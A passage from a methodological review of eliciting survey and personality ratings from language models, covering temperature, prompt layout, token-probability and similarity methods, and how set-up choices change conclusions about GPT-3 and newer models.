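| Tradition and achievement | 0.74 | −0.25 |

Over all 45 pairs, GPT-3's correlations correlate with the human ones at only about 0.13, and Miotto and colleagues acknowledge that there was little overlap. The comparison is imperfect because GESIS estimated the human correlations with a statistical model that corrects for measurement error, which makes them larger than ordinary correlations. The human correlations also reflect differences between people, whereas GPT-3's reflect differences between repeated runs of one model. Stronger correlations therefore mean that GPT-3's later answers depended on its earlier ones, but not that its answers were related to each other in the way people's are.

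#### A mistake in the human averages

More seriously, the claim that earlier answers made GPT-3's values more human relies on human averages that Miotto and colleagues took from the table of norms in the GESIS manual, where six of the ten labels appear to be wrong. The manual also lists the average for every item, and the score for a value should be the mean of its items. For example, the two security items average 4.77 and 4.82, so security should score about 4.80, but the table gives 3.54, which is the correct figure for power.

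| Value | Human average in the table of norms | Human average calculated from the items |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 4.79 | 4.63 |
| Stimulation | 4.63 | 3.65 |
| Hedonism | 3.64 | 4.03 |
| Achievement | 4.02 | 4.04 |
| Power | 4.03 | 3.54 |
| Security | 3.54 | 4.80 |

The other four values match. With the labels as published, GPT-3's average scores correlate with the human ones at 0.28 in the single-item layout and 0.71 in the layout with earlier answers, which supports the paper's conclusion. With corrected labels, the correlations are 0.62 and 0.27, so the single-item layout looks more human. At T = 1, that layout gives the same four highest values as people, in the same order: benevolence, universalism, security and self-direction.

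Ten values are too few to estimate these correlations precisely, and the layout with earlier answers does better when measured by average distance from the corrected human scores. GPT-3's scores differed from those by 1.15 points on average when each item was presented alone and by 0.99 points when the prompt included earlier answers. The single-item scores were further away because nearly all of them were too high. Including earlier answers brought the general level of the scores closer to people's but made the order of priorities less similar. People consider security important and stimulation relatively unimportant, whereas GPT-3 with earlier answers rated stimulation as important and security as relatively unimportant.

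### How the layout and temperature interact

In a partly completed questionnaire, temperature affects an answer twice, because it also affects the earlier answers in the prompt. Suppose a questionnaire has two items, each with a high and a low answer. At T = 1, the first answer is high with a probability of 0.6. The second is high with a probability of 0.9 after a high answer and 0.2 after a low one, so overall it is high with a probability of

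0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62

At T = 0.5, the first answer is high with a probability of 0.69. The other two probabilities become 0.99 and 0.06, so the second answer is high with a probability of 0.70. With greedy decoding, both answers are always high.

| Temperature | First answer high | Second high after a high answer | Second high after a low answer | Second high overall | Correlation between answers |
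|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 1 | 1 | Never needed | 1 | Undefined |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 0.06 | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.42 |

A small change to the first item can have a large effect on the whole form. If the probability of a high first answer were 0.4 instead of 0.6, the probability of a high second answer at T = 1 would drop from 0.62 to 0.48. With greedy decoding, it would drop from 1 to 0 because the first answer would now be low. A single greedy run of a 21-item questionnaire produces one such sequence of answers and doesn't show how close the model came to producing a different one.

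Temperature can also change the answers without changing their average. Suppose the first answer is equally likely to be high or low, and at T = 1 the second is high with probability 0.8 after a high first answer and 0.2 after a low one. The second answer is then high half the time at every temperature above zero, but the correlation between the answers rises from 0.60 at T = 1 to 0.88 at T = 0.5. Temperature similarly affected GPT-3's power score in the second layout, even though the score had no slope. Its standard deviation roughly doubled from 0.18 at T = 0.2 to 0.37 at T = 1, while the mean barely moved.

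With earlier answers in the prompt, three of the five values that scored 5 or more at T = 0 scored lower at T = 1. Hedonism fell from 5.0 to 3.68, and stimulation, which had the highest score at T = 0, fell from 6.0 to 4.91. These decreases don't fit the pattern Miotto and colleagues describe, in which a higher temperature made high scores higher and low scores lower. Benevolence and universalism, which rose, and security, which fell, do fit it.

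### Smaller changes in the personality test

GPT-3's HEXACO scores changed much less with temperature than its values scores did. The largest HEXACO change between T = 0.1 and T = 1 was in agreeableness, which rose from 3.10 to 3.28 on a five-point scale. The score for the value of power fell by 1.43 points over the same range, though on a six-point scale.

The researchers interpret these scores as an average, fairly consistent personality. But about half of HEXACO's items are reversed, so label bias alone would produce scores near the middle. The values scale has no reversed items, which could explain some of the difference between the two questionnaires' results.

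The paper's results and discussion sections also contradict each other on the effect of temperature. The results section reports significant slopes for five traits, with emotionality falling and extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness rising as temperature increased. The discussion section reports significant changes in all six traits and describes GPT-3 as more anxious and less extraverted, agreeable, conscientious and open at higher temperatures, the opposite of the results for all five traits.

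The HEXACO slopes in the results section don't match the table of averages. The reported slopes are −0.23 for emotionality and 0.40 for agreeableness, but the averages from T = 0.1 to T = 1 imply about −0.02 and 0.23. Missing answers may explain the mismatch. The researchers excluded 1.73 per cent of HEXACO answers, mostly because GPT-3 had replied in words, and one such reply among 60 items may have been enough to remove an entire run from the analysis. Judging by its degrees of freedom, the overall significance test used only 505 of the 1,001 runs. The slopes do match the averages for the values scale, where unusable replies were much rarer.

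### Missing controls and later experiments

The experiment did not include a reversed scale, which would have shown whether GPT-3 kept choosing "1" when "1" meant "not like me at all". Schelb and colleagues later ran such a test with the Beck Depression Inventory, which has 21 questions with answers numbered 0 to 3. They inverted the options and then converted the answers back to the original scale. The scores of GPT-4o mini and Llama fell enough to move them into a different severity category, while Qwen's rose slightly.

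Miotto and colleagues also kept the items in a fixed order and tested only one model. They acknowledge the second limitation and add that the questionnaires may have been in GPT-3's training data, which could produce coherent answers without stable values behind them. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* supports this concern by showing that models answered items for the same trait or value less consistently when the items were rewritten to give fewer clues about what they measured.

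No published study seems to have repeated the whole design with models from 2025 or 2026, although Kreutner and colleagues' software can switch between the layouts. The closest later experiment is *CAPE*, which tested seven models released between 2022 and 2024. *CAPE* gave each model 120 personality items, with and without its earlier answers in the prompt, and compared runs at temperatures of 0.5, 1 and 1.5. The next table shows the share of items that received the same score at all three temperatures.

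| Model | Single items | Earlier answers shown |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 41% | 72% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 71% | 90% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 90% | 93% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 72% | 68% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40% | 24% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 88% | 94% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 46% | 58% |

Earlier answers made five of the seven models less sensitive to temperature, much as they did for most of GPT-3's values. They made Llama 3.1 8B more sensitive, and Claude 3.5 Haiku slightly more so. The two-item example suggests that sensitivity can increase because a difference between two runs in an early answer carries over to later ones.

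*CAPE* also tested label copying directly, by replacing all the earlier answers in the conversation with the neutral option (c). Models normally chose this option two or three times in 120 items. After the replacement, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo chose it 30 to 35 times, and Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B switched to it completely. GPT-3 evidently didn't copy its first answer in the values experiment, but a researcher using Gemini or Llama might mistake copying for a coherent personality. Gemini and Llama were also sensitive to the order of the questions, while the GPT models gave similar profiles in every order.

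Other recent experiments test only parts of this design. In *Decoding Emergent Big Five Traits in Large Language Models*, Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou (2025) gave six open models the 60-item Big Five Inventory-2, one item per prompt, at 21 temperatures from 0 to 2. Extraversion rose with temperature, as it had for GPT-3, and neuroticism fell. Agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness showed no significant change. They collected only one answer per item at each temperature and analysed the six models together, so opposite changes in different models could have cancelled out.

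*EMNLP* (2025) applied HEXACO, the personality test given to GPT-3, to newer models playing a teacher. Scores were broadly stable across temperatures, with mild changes in honesty-humility and conscientiousness. For GPT-3, honesty-humility was the only trait without a significant slope across temperatures. All three studies found small effects of temperature on personality scores, but not consistently on the same traits.

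*Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?* (2026) combines earlier answers with different temperatures, though it studies simulated people instead of a model's own values. The researchers gave three models answers to one questionnaire, had them complete another, and compared the correlation between the two questionnaires with the correlation in human data. For all three models, the error grew as the temperature rose above the model's default. A higher temperature also weakens the link between an answer and the one before it in the two-item example.

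## Turning the model's output into a rating

Miotto and colleagues had GPT-3 generate written answers and averaged up to 100 of them per item. They could also have recorded a single answer, looked up the probabilities of the digits, or asked for an explanation before the rating. These methods don't all estimate the same quantity.

### Ways to read off a rating

| Method | What it estimates | What it discards |
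|---|---|---|
| Likeliest answer (greedy decoding) | The most probable rating | How probable the other ratings were |
| One sampled answer | The mean, with a large random error | Nearly all information about the spread |
| Average of many samples | The mean at the chosen temperature and top-p | The spread, unless the researcher keeps the separate answers |
| Probability-weighted mean | The mean at temperature 1, for replies that start with a rating | All other replies, and the spread |
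| Rating after written reasoning | The answer that follows a justification | The answer the model would have given at once |
| Stated distribution | The percentages the model writes down for each answer | How often it would actually give each answer |
| Free text mapped to a scale | The rating that best fits a written reply, according to a second model or program | Reasons and conditions in the reply |

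Suppose again that a model gives the ratings 1 to 5 probabilities of 5, 10, 20, 25 and 40 per cent. Greedy decoding returns 5. A single sample can be any of the five ratings and has a standard deviation of 1.19. The average of 100 samples at a temperature of 1 is usually within about 0.12 of the true mean, 3.85. Weighting each rating by its probability gives exactly 3.85 with one request.

### The probability-weighted mean

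In *Can GPT replace human raters?*, GPT-3.5 Turbo rated the metaphor "Evolution is a lottery". The researchers retrieved its three likeliest answers, which were 2 with a probability of 0.768, 3 with 0.195 and 1 with 0.037. (The paper calls these log probabilities, but the logarithm of a probability is never positive.) The weighted mean is

2 × 0.768 + 3 × 0.195 + 1 × 0.037 = 2.158

Greedy decoding gives a whole-number rating, such as 2. Decimal ratings are useful because the human rating of a metaphor is an average over many people. On a seven-point scale, whole-number ratings would sort hundreds of metaphors into at most seven groups.

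The researchers set the temperature to 0, so the written answer should always be 2. The software evidently calculated the probabilities before applying the temperature, because otherwise 2 would have had a probability of 1. Three answers were enough for this metaphor, since their probabilities add up to 1. In the invented distribution above, the three likeliest answers account for only 85 per cent of the probability, and leaving out the rest would raise the mean, as top-p truncation does.

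Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, tested whether the weighted mean is also more accurate. They had four models judge pairs of chatbot replies and checked whether the models favoured the reply that people had preferred. The weighted mean did better than the most likely answer in 92 of 120 comparisons. Ties explain much of the difference. When Llama 3.1 8B scored each reply separately from 1 to 9, its most likely score was the same for both replies in 35 per cent of pairs. In those pairs, the weighted mean was higher for the preferred reply 69 per cent of the time. With a 99-point scale, Llama's ties fell only to 24 per cent, and GPT-4o's rose from 17 to 20 per cent. The experiment tested rankings, so it doesn't show whether a score of 7.3 is closer to the right mark than 7.

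### When the reply does not start with a rating

A model's first token may not be a rating. Suppose it is "I" with a probability of 0.9, as in "I don't have personal opinions, but", while the letters A, B and C have probabilities of 0.02, 0.01 and 0.03. A program that compares only the letters will record C, even though a reply that starts with "I" may go on to choose A or refuse to choose. Once the program has rescaled the three probabilities to add up to 1, the result no longer shows that they originally totaled only 0.06.

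Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, measured how often a model's most likely first letter differs from the answer it writes. They gave 414 opinion questions from Pew surveys to six instruction-tuned models, with ten answer orders per question. To identify the written answers, they trained a classifier on hand-labelled replies, which was 99 per cent accurate. The letter and the written answer differed in 66.2 per cent of cases for Llama 2 7B and 13.3 per cent for Llama 2 70B. Refusals were a major cause, since the 7B model refused to answer about half the questions, but many mismatches did not involve refusals.

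Stricter instructions, such as asking for a reply that starts with a single letter, reduced the mismatch in five of the six models. Showing an example of the format was less successful. When the example ended with "Answer: C", C was Llama 2 70B's most likely first letter about 85 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent under the strictest instruction. Its written answers were more evenly divided. The model had apparently copied the example's label when predicting its first token, as GPT-3 did with solved examples in *Calibrate Before Use*.

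The choice of method also affected scores on questions with correct answers. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, Llama 2 7B scored 41.0 per cent on its written answers and 34.9 per cent on its first letters. *Look at the Text* (2024) found that written answers were less sensitive to changes in the prompt. But the two methods were about equally stable for a Mistral model, because its first letters usually matched its written answers.

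These percentages come from models released in 2023 and are weak evidence of how often current models do the same. A researcher can easily check for the problem by adding up the probabilities of the valid ratings before rescaling them. If the total is far below 1, the weighted mean is based on replies that the model would rarely write.

### Reasoning before the rating

A researcher can ask the model to justify its answer before it gives a rating. The probability of rating k is then

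P(k) = sum of P(text) × P(k | text) over all possible justifications

This sum covers too many possible justifications to compute, so the researcher has to sample complete replies. The digit probabilities at the end of one reply give only P(k | text) for that justification. Suppose half of a model's justifications lead to a 2 and half to a 4, and the rating is certain once the justification is written. The rating then has a standard deviation of 0 after any single justification, but a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1 over many replies.

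*Cherry-pick Override* (2026) reports this problem in an experiment with models used as judges. The required format put the reasoning first, so the model had already settled on a verdict before stating it. The probabilities of the verdict tokens therefore couldn't show whether another verdict had been plausible.

Wang, Zhang and Choi found that score distributions were narrower when models reasoned before scoring, in every case they measured. When GPT-4o scored single replies from one of the two test collections, the standard deviation was 0.103 without reasoning and 0.039 with it, with scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1. When the researchers used the weighted mean of the models' scores, accuracy was higher without reasoning in 30 of 40 comparisons. But reasoning helped most of the smaller models when they directly named the better of two replies. The researchers generated one justification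 per case with greedy decoding, so their standard deviations don't include any variation between justifications.

Greedy decoding can also fail to give the model's most likely rating, because it chooses the most likely token at each step. Suppose 40 per cent of a model's justifications start with the same word and end in a 5. The other 60 per cent are split evenly among six other first words, and all end in a 3. Greedy decoding gives a 5, although most sampled replies would give a 3.

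### Four models answer the World Values Survey

In *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, Libovický (2026) compared reasoning with immediate answers, and greedy decoding with sampling. He adapted 143 prompts from the World Values Survey and left out questions about income, health and personal experience, which models would probably refuse to answer. Four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters answered in English, German and Czech. One version of each prompt asked for only a number, and the other for a step-by-step justification followed by a number. Each run put the whole questionnaire into a single conversation. Sampling used a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.9.

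He rescaled all answers to run from 0 to 1 and calculated the mean squared difference between the model's answers and a country's average answers. The next table gives the results for the English prompts and the American survey. The last column, explained below, compares the correlations between answers.

| Model and prompt | Squared difference, greedy | Squared difference, sampled | Correlation distance, sampled |
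|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, number only | 0.098 | 0.073 | 1.26 |
| Llama 3 8B, reasoning first | 0.088 | 0.059 | 1.29 |
| Mistral 7B, number only | 0.094 | 0.041 | 1.17 |
| Mistral 7B, reasoning first | 0.188 | 0.022 | 1.62 |
| EuroLLM 9B, number only | 0.165 | 0.059 | 1.56 |
| EuroLLM 9B, reasoning first | 0.130 | 0.125 | 1.74 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, number only | 0.082 | 0.074 | 2.13 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, reasoning first | 0.199 | 0.062 | 1.25 |

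The same measure gives between 0.009 and 0.024 for pairs of Western countries, and 0.069 for Germany and Iran, the most distant pair among the six countries in the study. With reasoning, Mistral is about as close to Americans as the British are to the Czechs when its answers are sampled, but much further from Americans than Germany is from Iran when decoding is greedy. In Czech, sampling also reduced its difference from the American answers, from 0.163 to 0.039.

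Some of this gap would appear even if a model had learned the distribution of people's answers perfectly, because greedy decoding returns only the most likely rating. For the invented distribution above, this effect alone gives a squared difference of 0.083 on the 0-to-1 scale. A greedy result of 0.08 or 0.09 is therefore weak evidence that a model's values differ from people's. Mistral's 0.188 is larger, perhaps because greedy decoding produced one unusual line of reasoning.

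Libovický also used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to compare whole distributions. He writes that sampling often gave much higher values than greedy decoding, but in his table for the American survey, sampling gave lower values in seven of eight cases. Mistral with reasoning again came closest to the human answers, at 0.26 with sampling and 1.95 with greedy decoding.

He recommends combining reasoning with sampling. The evidence is stronger for sampling, which reduced the squared difference in all eight rows. With sampling, reasoning brought Llama, Mistral and Qwen closer to the American averages, but it more than doubled EuroLLM's difference.

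#### Matching averages with different correlations

Neither measure captures which answers occur together. Suppose half of a population agrees with each of two statements, and 65 per cent of those who agree with the first also agree with the second. The correlation between the two answers is 0.3. Now suppose a model agrees with both statements in half of its runs and with neither in the other half. It matches the human distribution for each statement, but the correlation between its answers is 1.

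To detect such differences, Libovický treated each sampled conversation as one respondent and calculated the correlation between every pair of questions. He did the same for the human respondents, subtracted one table of correlations from the other, and measured the overall size of the difference with the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. (The published values are too small for 143 questions without some rescaling, so only comparisons between them are meaningful.)

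For pairs of countries, this distance is between 0.64 and 0.95. Mistral with reasoning had a distance of 1.62 from the American answers, although its averages were the closest of all. Its correlations were too strong, particularly among questions about social and political attitudes. Their overall size was 2.80, compared with 1.66 for Americans. Someone who answered like Mistral would hold more uniform opinions than most people do.

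The format may have contributed to this because each conversation kept the earlier answers and justifications in the prompt, so an early position could influence many later answers. Reasoning doesn't always strengthen the correlations. In Qwen, it reduced their overall size from 3.33 to 1.52, close to the American value, and the distance from 2.13 to 1.25.

### Eight methods for simulating voters

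*Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) compared eight ways of getting an answer from a model that is playing a described person. The study collected 32 million responses from ten open-weight models, counting two Qwen models twice, once with reasoning and once without. The models predicted votes in the 2016 American election and the 2017 and 2025 German elections, and answers to seven American attitude questions on five-point scales.

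Three methods use token probabilities. One reads them from the first token, another first restricts the model's vocabulary to the answer options, and the third reads them after a fixed opening such as "My answer is". In restricted choice, the software forces the model to write one valid option in a simple data format. Restricted reasoning adds a justification before that option. A stated distribution requires a percentage for each option. In the other two methods, the model writes freely, and a second request to the same model turns the text into either one answer or a distribution.

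The next table shows the change in the F1 score compared with reading the first token. F1 measures accuracy from 0 to 1, and this version weights rare and common answers equally. The last column shows how well the largest models' answers agreed when the researchers reversed the options or replaced their wording with letters. A score of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is the level expected by chance.

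| Method | US vote 2016 | German vote 2017 | Attitude questions | Agreement between versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token | Reference | Reference | Reference | 0.27 |
| First token, restricted vocabulary | +0.082 | +0.051 | −0.032 | 0.53 |
| Fixed opening | +0.013 (n.s.) | +0.069 | −0.021 | 0.32 |
| Restricted choice | +0.148 | +0.242 | +0.015 (n.s.) | 0.74 |
| Restricted reasoning | +0.138 | +0.219 | +0.052 | 0.69 |
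| Stated distribution | +0.118 | +0.233 | +0.011 (n.s.) | 0.60 |
| Free text, one answer | +0.127 | +0.215 | +0.037 | 0.76 |
| Free text, distribution | +0.114 | +0.212 | +0.018 | 0.69 |

Ahnert and colleagues advise against the token-probability methods and recommend trying the restricted methods first. The evidence for this is strong for votes. The differences are much smaller for the attitude questions, which are the only ones with a rating scale, and restricted choice is not significantly better there than reading the first token.

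Restricted choice also selects tokens by their probabilities, so its good results are evidence that these probabilities can be useful. Unlike the token-probability methods, it takes them from inside a data format. The researchers suggest that this format resembles the tasks in instruction tuning. Invalid answers also lowered the scores of the token-probability methods, especially in reasoning models.

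Stated distributions did well in all four surveys at matching the distribution of answers within groups such as women or residents of one state. This fits Jang and colleagues' argument that tuned models can describe a distribution they cannot sample from. Reasoning gave no consistent advantage, even in the two models designed for it. The free-text methods used far more computing time.

The experiment found no clear difference between greedy decoding and sampling either, unlike Libovický's. This may be because the experiment's prompts described thousands of different people, so even greedy answers could vary from one person to the next. Libovický's prompts did not describe a person, so sampling was the only source of variety.

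### Rating free text by similarity

Maier, Rismal and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings*, never ask the simulated person for a number. GPT-4o or Gemini 2.0 Flash plays a consumer, looks at a proposed product and writes briefly how likely it would be to buy it. Like Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl's simple predictor, the method then compares embeddings, here those of the reply and of five reference statements, one for each rating. The more similar the reply is to a statement, the more probability that rating receives:

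p(r) = [s(r) − s(min)] / [sum of (s(j) − s(min)) over all ratings j]

Here s(r) is the similarity to the statement for rating r, and s(min) is the lowest of the five similarities. Suppose the similarities for the ratings 1 to 5 are 0.60, 0.62, 0.66, 0.70 and 0.68. The probabilities are then 0, 8, 23, 38 and 31 per cent, with a mean of 3.92. Even opposite statements about buying a product have similar embeddings, so without the subtraction all five probabilities would be close to 20 per cent and the mean would be 3.07.

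The researchers compared this method with two others on 57 surveys of personal care products, which had 9,300 human respondents. In the direct method, the model replied with a number. In the follow-up method, the model replied in text, which a new session of the same model then rated. The ranking score is the correlation between simulated and human average ratings of the products, divided by the correlation between two random halves of the human sample. The similarity of distributions is 1 minus the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of simulated and human ratings.

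| Model and method | Ranking score | Similarity of distributions | Mean rating (people: 4.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, direct | 82% | 0.26 | 2.96 |
| GPT-4o, follow-up | 85% | 0.72 | 3.67 |
| GPT-4o, similarity | 90% | 0.88 | 3.77 |
| Gemini, direct | 80% | 0.39 | 3.17 |
| Gemini, follow-up | 92% | 0.59 | 3.33 |
| Gemini, similarity | 91% | 0.80 | 3.51 |

The direct method mostly produced 3s, while people mostly answered 4 or 5. Its occasional 2s and 4s still ranked the products fairly well. When GPT-4o saw only a text description of each product, direct ratings scored 90 per cent on ranking, compared with 83 per cent for the similarity method. So free text has a clearer advantage for the distribution of ratings than for the ranking.

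The formula produces part of that realistic distribution because it spreads almost any reply over several ratings. Matching the distribution was also easy in these surveys because people gave similar ratings to all 57 products. When the researchers removed the consumers' descriptions from Gemini's prompts, the similarity of distributions rose from 0.80 to 0.91, but the ranking score dropped from 91 to 16 per cent, so the simulated ratings contained far less information about the products.

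Seven of the nine authors work for PyMC Labs, a data consultancy, and the other two for Colgate-Palmolive, which sells personal care products. Both companies could benefit from a cheap substitute for consumer surveys. The authors adjusted the reference statements by hand using the same 57 surveys, and acknowledge that the statements may work less well elsewhere. On a new question about how relevant a product was, Gemini's similarity ratings had a ranking score of 82 per cent and its follow-up ratings 91 per cent.

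Vera Pichardo (2026), in *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data*, tested a variant of the method on 69 replies covering eight kinds of question. The variant assigned the expected rating to about two-thirds of the replies and was within one point for 91 per cent. When asked to rate the replies directly, Claude Haiku 4.5 was right 87 per cent of the time and GPT-4o 83 per cent.

Vera Pichardo defends the similarity method because it avoids having a model grade its own writing. However, when GPT-4o rated texts written by Claude, its errors varied about as little as Claude's own, so self-grading doesn't seem to explain the low variation. In a pilot test with 17 replies, using everyday sentences such as "I regret using this" as reference statements gave 29 percentage points more exact matches than using formal survey phrases.

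## When the choice of set-up changes the conclusion

Once a researcher has turned a model's output into ratings, the next step is usually a conclusion about the model or about the people it simulates. The reasoning often goes like this:

1. The model gave these ratings under this set-up.
2. Other reasonable set-ups would give similar ratings.
3. Such ratings reflect a lasting property of the model, or the opinions of a human group.

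Therefore, the model has that property, or can stand in for that group.

In Miotto and colleagues' experiment, security was GPT-3's third most important value when the prompt contained a single item, but second to last when the prompt included earlier answers. Premise 2 is therefore false for the claim that GPT-3 valued security highly. Premise 3 can fail even when premise 2 holds. For example, GPT-3.5 chose a kiss from a film star over 50 dollars in both answer orders, while people were almost evenly split. If different set-ups give different ratings, one set of ratings may still match a human group's, but we can't tell which one from the ratings alone.

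How similar the ratings from different set-ups have to be depends on the conclusion. Means of 3.6 in one set-up and 4.2 in another both support the claim that a model agrees with a statement. Means of 2.8 and 3.2 are closer together, but they fall on opposite sides of the midpoint, so only the higher one supports that claim.

### Simulated people in 252 configurations

Researchers rarely have a strong reason to prefer one set-up. According to *Validating LLMs in social science* (2026), social scientists who use language models face many important choices with little general guidance, and they report those choices inconsistently. Researchers who compare a few prompts first can only identify the best of those they tried.

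Cummins (2025) tested how much such choices matter in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* by simulating 85 people who had completed two psychological scales. One scale measures the belief that people get what they deserve, and the other compares gut feelings towards African Americans and European Americans. Cummins used five models at four temperatures and four reasoning models at two levels of reasoning effort, for 28 combinations. Combining these with three amounts of personal information and three layouts (all items at once, one scale per prompt, or one item per prompt) gave 252 configurations.

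The real people's scores on the two scales correlated at 0.26. In the simulated samples, the correlation ranged from −0.40 to 0.78. Depending on the configuration, a researcher could have concluded that the two attitudes were positively related, unrelated, or negatively related.

Part of this range comes from differences in the model and the description of the respondent, which are separate from the elicitation set-up. In one series of results, only the temperature varies, and every result uses GPT-3.5 with full personal information and one item per prompt.

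| Temperature | Correlation between the scales (people: 0.26) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.24 |
| 1.5 | −0.18 |

With 85 respondents, a correlation has a standard error of about 0.11, so the differences between the first three rows could be due to chance. The drop to −0.18 is harder to attribute to chance, although Cummins chose this series because it contains the most accurate configuration, which makes its neighbours look worse. Randomness in the model's output can't explain the full range of results, because the 31 usable configurations with a temperature of 0 also ranged from −0.40 to 0.78.

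The human correlation is itself imprecise. Cummins repeatedly split the 85 people into two halves, and the correlations in the two halves typically differed by 0.24. The simulated samples typically differed from the correlation in a half by 0.26, so on average they estimated it about as well as another 40 or so people did. But the configuration that most often came closer than the other human half gave the model no information about the respondents and asked for each scale in a separate prompt. Nothing connected a simulated person's answers on the two scales, so any correlation between them arose by chance.

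The configurations also did poorly at ranking people. The best rank correlation with the real scores was 0.40 for belief in a just world and 0.22 for gut feelings. Configurations that ranked people better on belief in a just world tended to make larger errors in the correlation between the scales, so no single configuration was best.

### Another look at the simulated voters

Cummins then returned to the experiment in which Argyle and colleagues had GPT-3 fill in missing answers in interviews with real voters. He used 500 of the voters and four newer models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, GPT-5 mini and Llama 3.3. The prompt presented the known answers as an interview, a narrative profile or a list of bullet points, and either included or left out the voter's political attitudes. Combining these options with different temperatures and reasoning efforts gave 66 configurations.

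For each configuration, Cummins calculated Cramér's V for every pair of questions and correlated these values with the human ones. A correlation of 1 would mean the simulated answers had the same pattern of strong and weak relationships as the real ones. The original GPT-3 answers scored 0.72. Of the 66 new configurations, 53 produced enough usable answers, and their scores ranged from 0.23 to 0.84, with a median of 0.58. Some models refused to predict a person's age, gender or race. When these three questions were left out, all 66 were usable, and scores ranged from 0.01 to 0.86.

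The lowest score, 0.23, came from Llama 3.3 at a temperature of 0, with the interview format and no political attitudes. The highest, 0.84, came from GPT-3.5 at a temperature of 1.5, with a narrative profile and all the information. These two configurations differ in every respect, so comparing them doesn't show which choice mattered. The highest score must also have come from fewer than 100 complete respondents, because no configuration with at least that many scored above 0.78. Chance relationships with age, which raised Cramér's V in the original study, are stronger in small samples and may have inflated the score by making the simulated and human patterns look more alike. Even among the larger samples, scores ranged from 0.23 to 0.78.

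These results undermine any claim that language models reproduce relationships between people's answers whatever the model and prompt. They don't show that Argyle and colleagues were wrong about GPT-3. Their values of V differed from the human ones by 0.05 on average, less than in any of the 53 new configurations, though they also had more respondents.

A configuration that matches some of the human data may not match the rest. Cummins chose the best configuration on half of the people and tested it on the other half. This worked for the voters, where the score fell only from 0.88 to 0.80. But on the two psychological scales, the best configuration missed the human correlation by 0.003 in the first half and by 0.381 in the second. A configuration that does well on one survey may also do poorly on another. GPT-3.5 with full information at a temperature of 1.5 did best on the voters but ranked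 only at the 27th percentile on the correlation between the two scales.

### Which conclusions survive

Cummins's results are not unusual. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) reports 2,430 configurations of a test for anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to move towards a number they have just seen. Some configurations produced a stronger effect than people usually show, some produced none, and some produced the opposite effect.

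One objection is that a large grid will include set-ups that no careful researcher would use. The sociologist Katrin Auspurg argues that researchers who mechanically combine every possible specification of a statistical regression, including unjustified ones, can greatly overstate the uncertainty of a finding (Quantitative Social Research, *New PNAS Letter by Prof. Katrin Auspurg*, 2025). The same could happen with language models, because a temperature of 1.5 sometimes produces nonsense and some prompts leave out useful information, such as a voter's politics. But premise 2 would still fail in Cummins's first study without the high temperatures, because the configurations at a temperature of 0 covered the whole range on their own.

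Some conclusions do hold across many set-ups. Crainic, Yee and Koh, in *The Prompt Is the Analytic Choice*, had six models answer three questions from the 2024 American National Election Studies. They varied the model, the persona, the framing of the question, the style of the system prompt, the temperature and the number of solved examples, in a grid of 2,592 cells. They measured the importance of each choice with η² (eta squared), the share of the variance in the responses that goes with that choice:

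η² = (sum of squares between the options) / (total sum of squares)

On gun control, the framing of the question had an η² of 0.160, about two and a half times the model's 0.065. On the other two questions, the model mattered most. Temperature did not matter most on any of the three.

The difference between simulated Democrats and Republicans kept its direction in 95 per cent of cases on two of the questions and 83 per cent on the third. This supports the reply that large contrasts can persist even when exact ratings change. A researcher who only wants to know which party favours a policy more may get the same answer from almost any reasonable prompt.

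On the questions that Crainic and colleagues considered well posed, the gap between the simulated parties was 1.71 to 2.17 times as large as the gap in the human survey. Premise 2 can therefore be true of a political difference while premise 3 is only half true, because the models get the direction of the difference right but exaggerate its size. Averaging over more prompts would not correct an exaggeration that most of the prompts share.

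Smaller contrasts are less reliable. In 2023, political scientists had ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo play the 7,530 survey participants whom Kreutner and colleagues later used, and rate the same social groups from cold to warm. The average ratings were close to the human ones. The researchers then used regressions to estimate how feelings varied with each characteristic, such as age or ideology, with the others held constant. Of these estimates, 48 per cent differed significantly from the human ones, and about a third of those had the opposite sign, so roughly one estimate in seven would have led to the reverse conclusion.

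### Are opinions less stable than knowledge?

Changes to a prompt also affect answers to factual questions, so unstable ratings might have little to do with opinions. Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, compared the two kinds of question. They gave models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families three tests with correct answers and three collections of questions about values and politics. All the answers came from greedy decoding, to exclude random variation. For each question and type of change, they calculated

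C = (number of versions with the most common answer) / (number of valid versions)

If seven of ten versions of a prompt lead to "agree", C is 0.7. C averaged 0.849 for questions with correct answers and 0.787 for questions of opinion.

| Change to the prompt | Correct answers | Opinions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of the answers | 0.485 | 0.328 | 0.157 |
| Spacing, separators and other formatting | 0.873 | 0.743 | 0.130 |
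| Labels | 0.827 | 0.771 | 0.057 |
| Paraphrased instruction | 0.938 | 0.888 | 0.050 |
| Spelling mistakes | 0.938 | 0.917 | 0.021 |
| Logically equivalent instruction | 0.943 | 0.928 | 0.015 |
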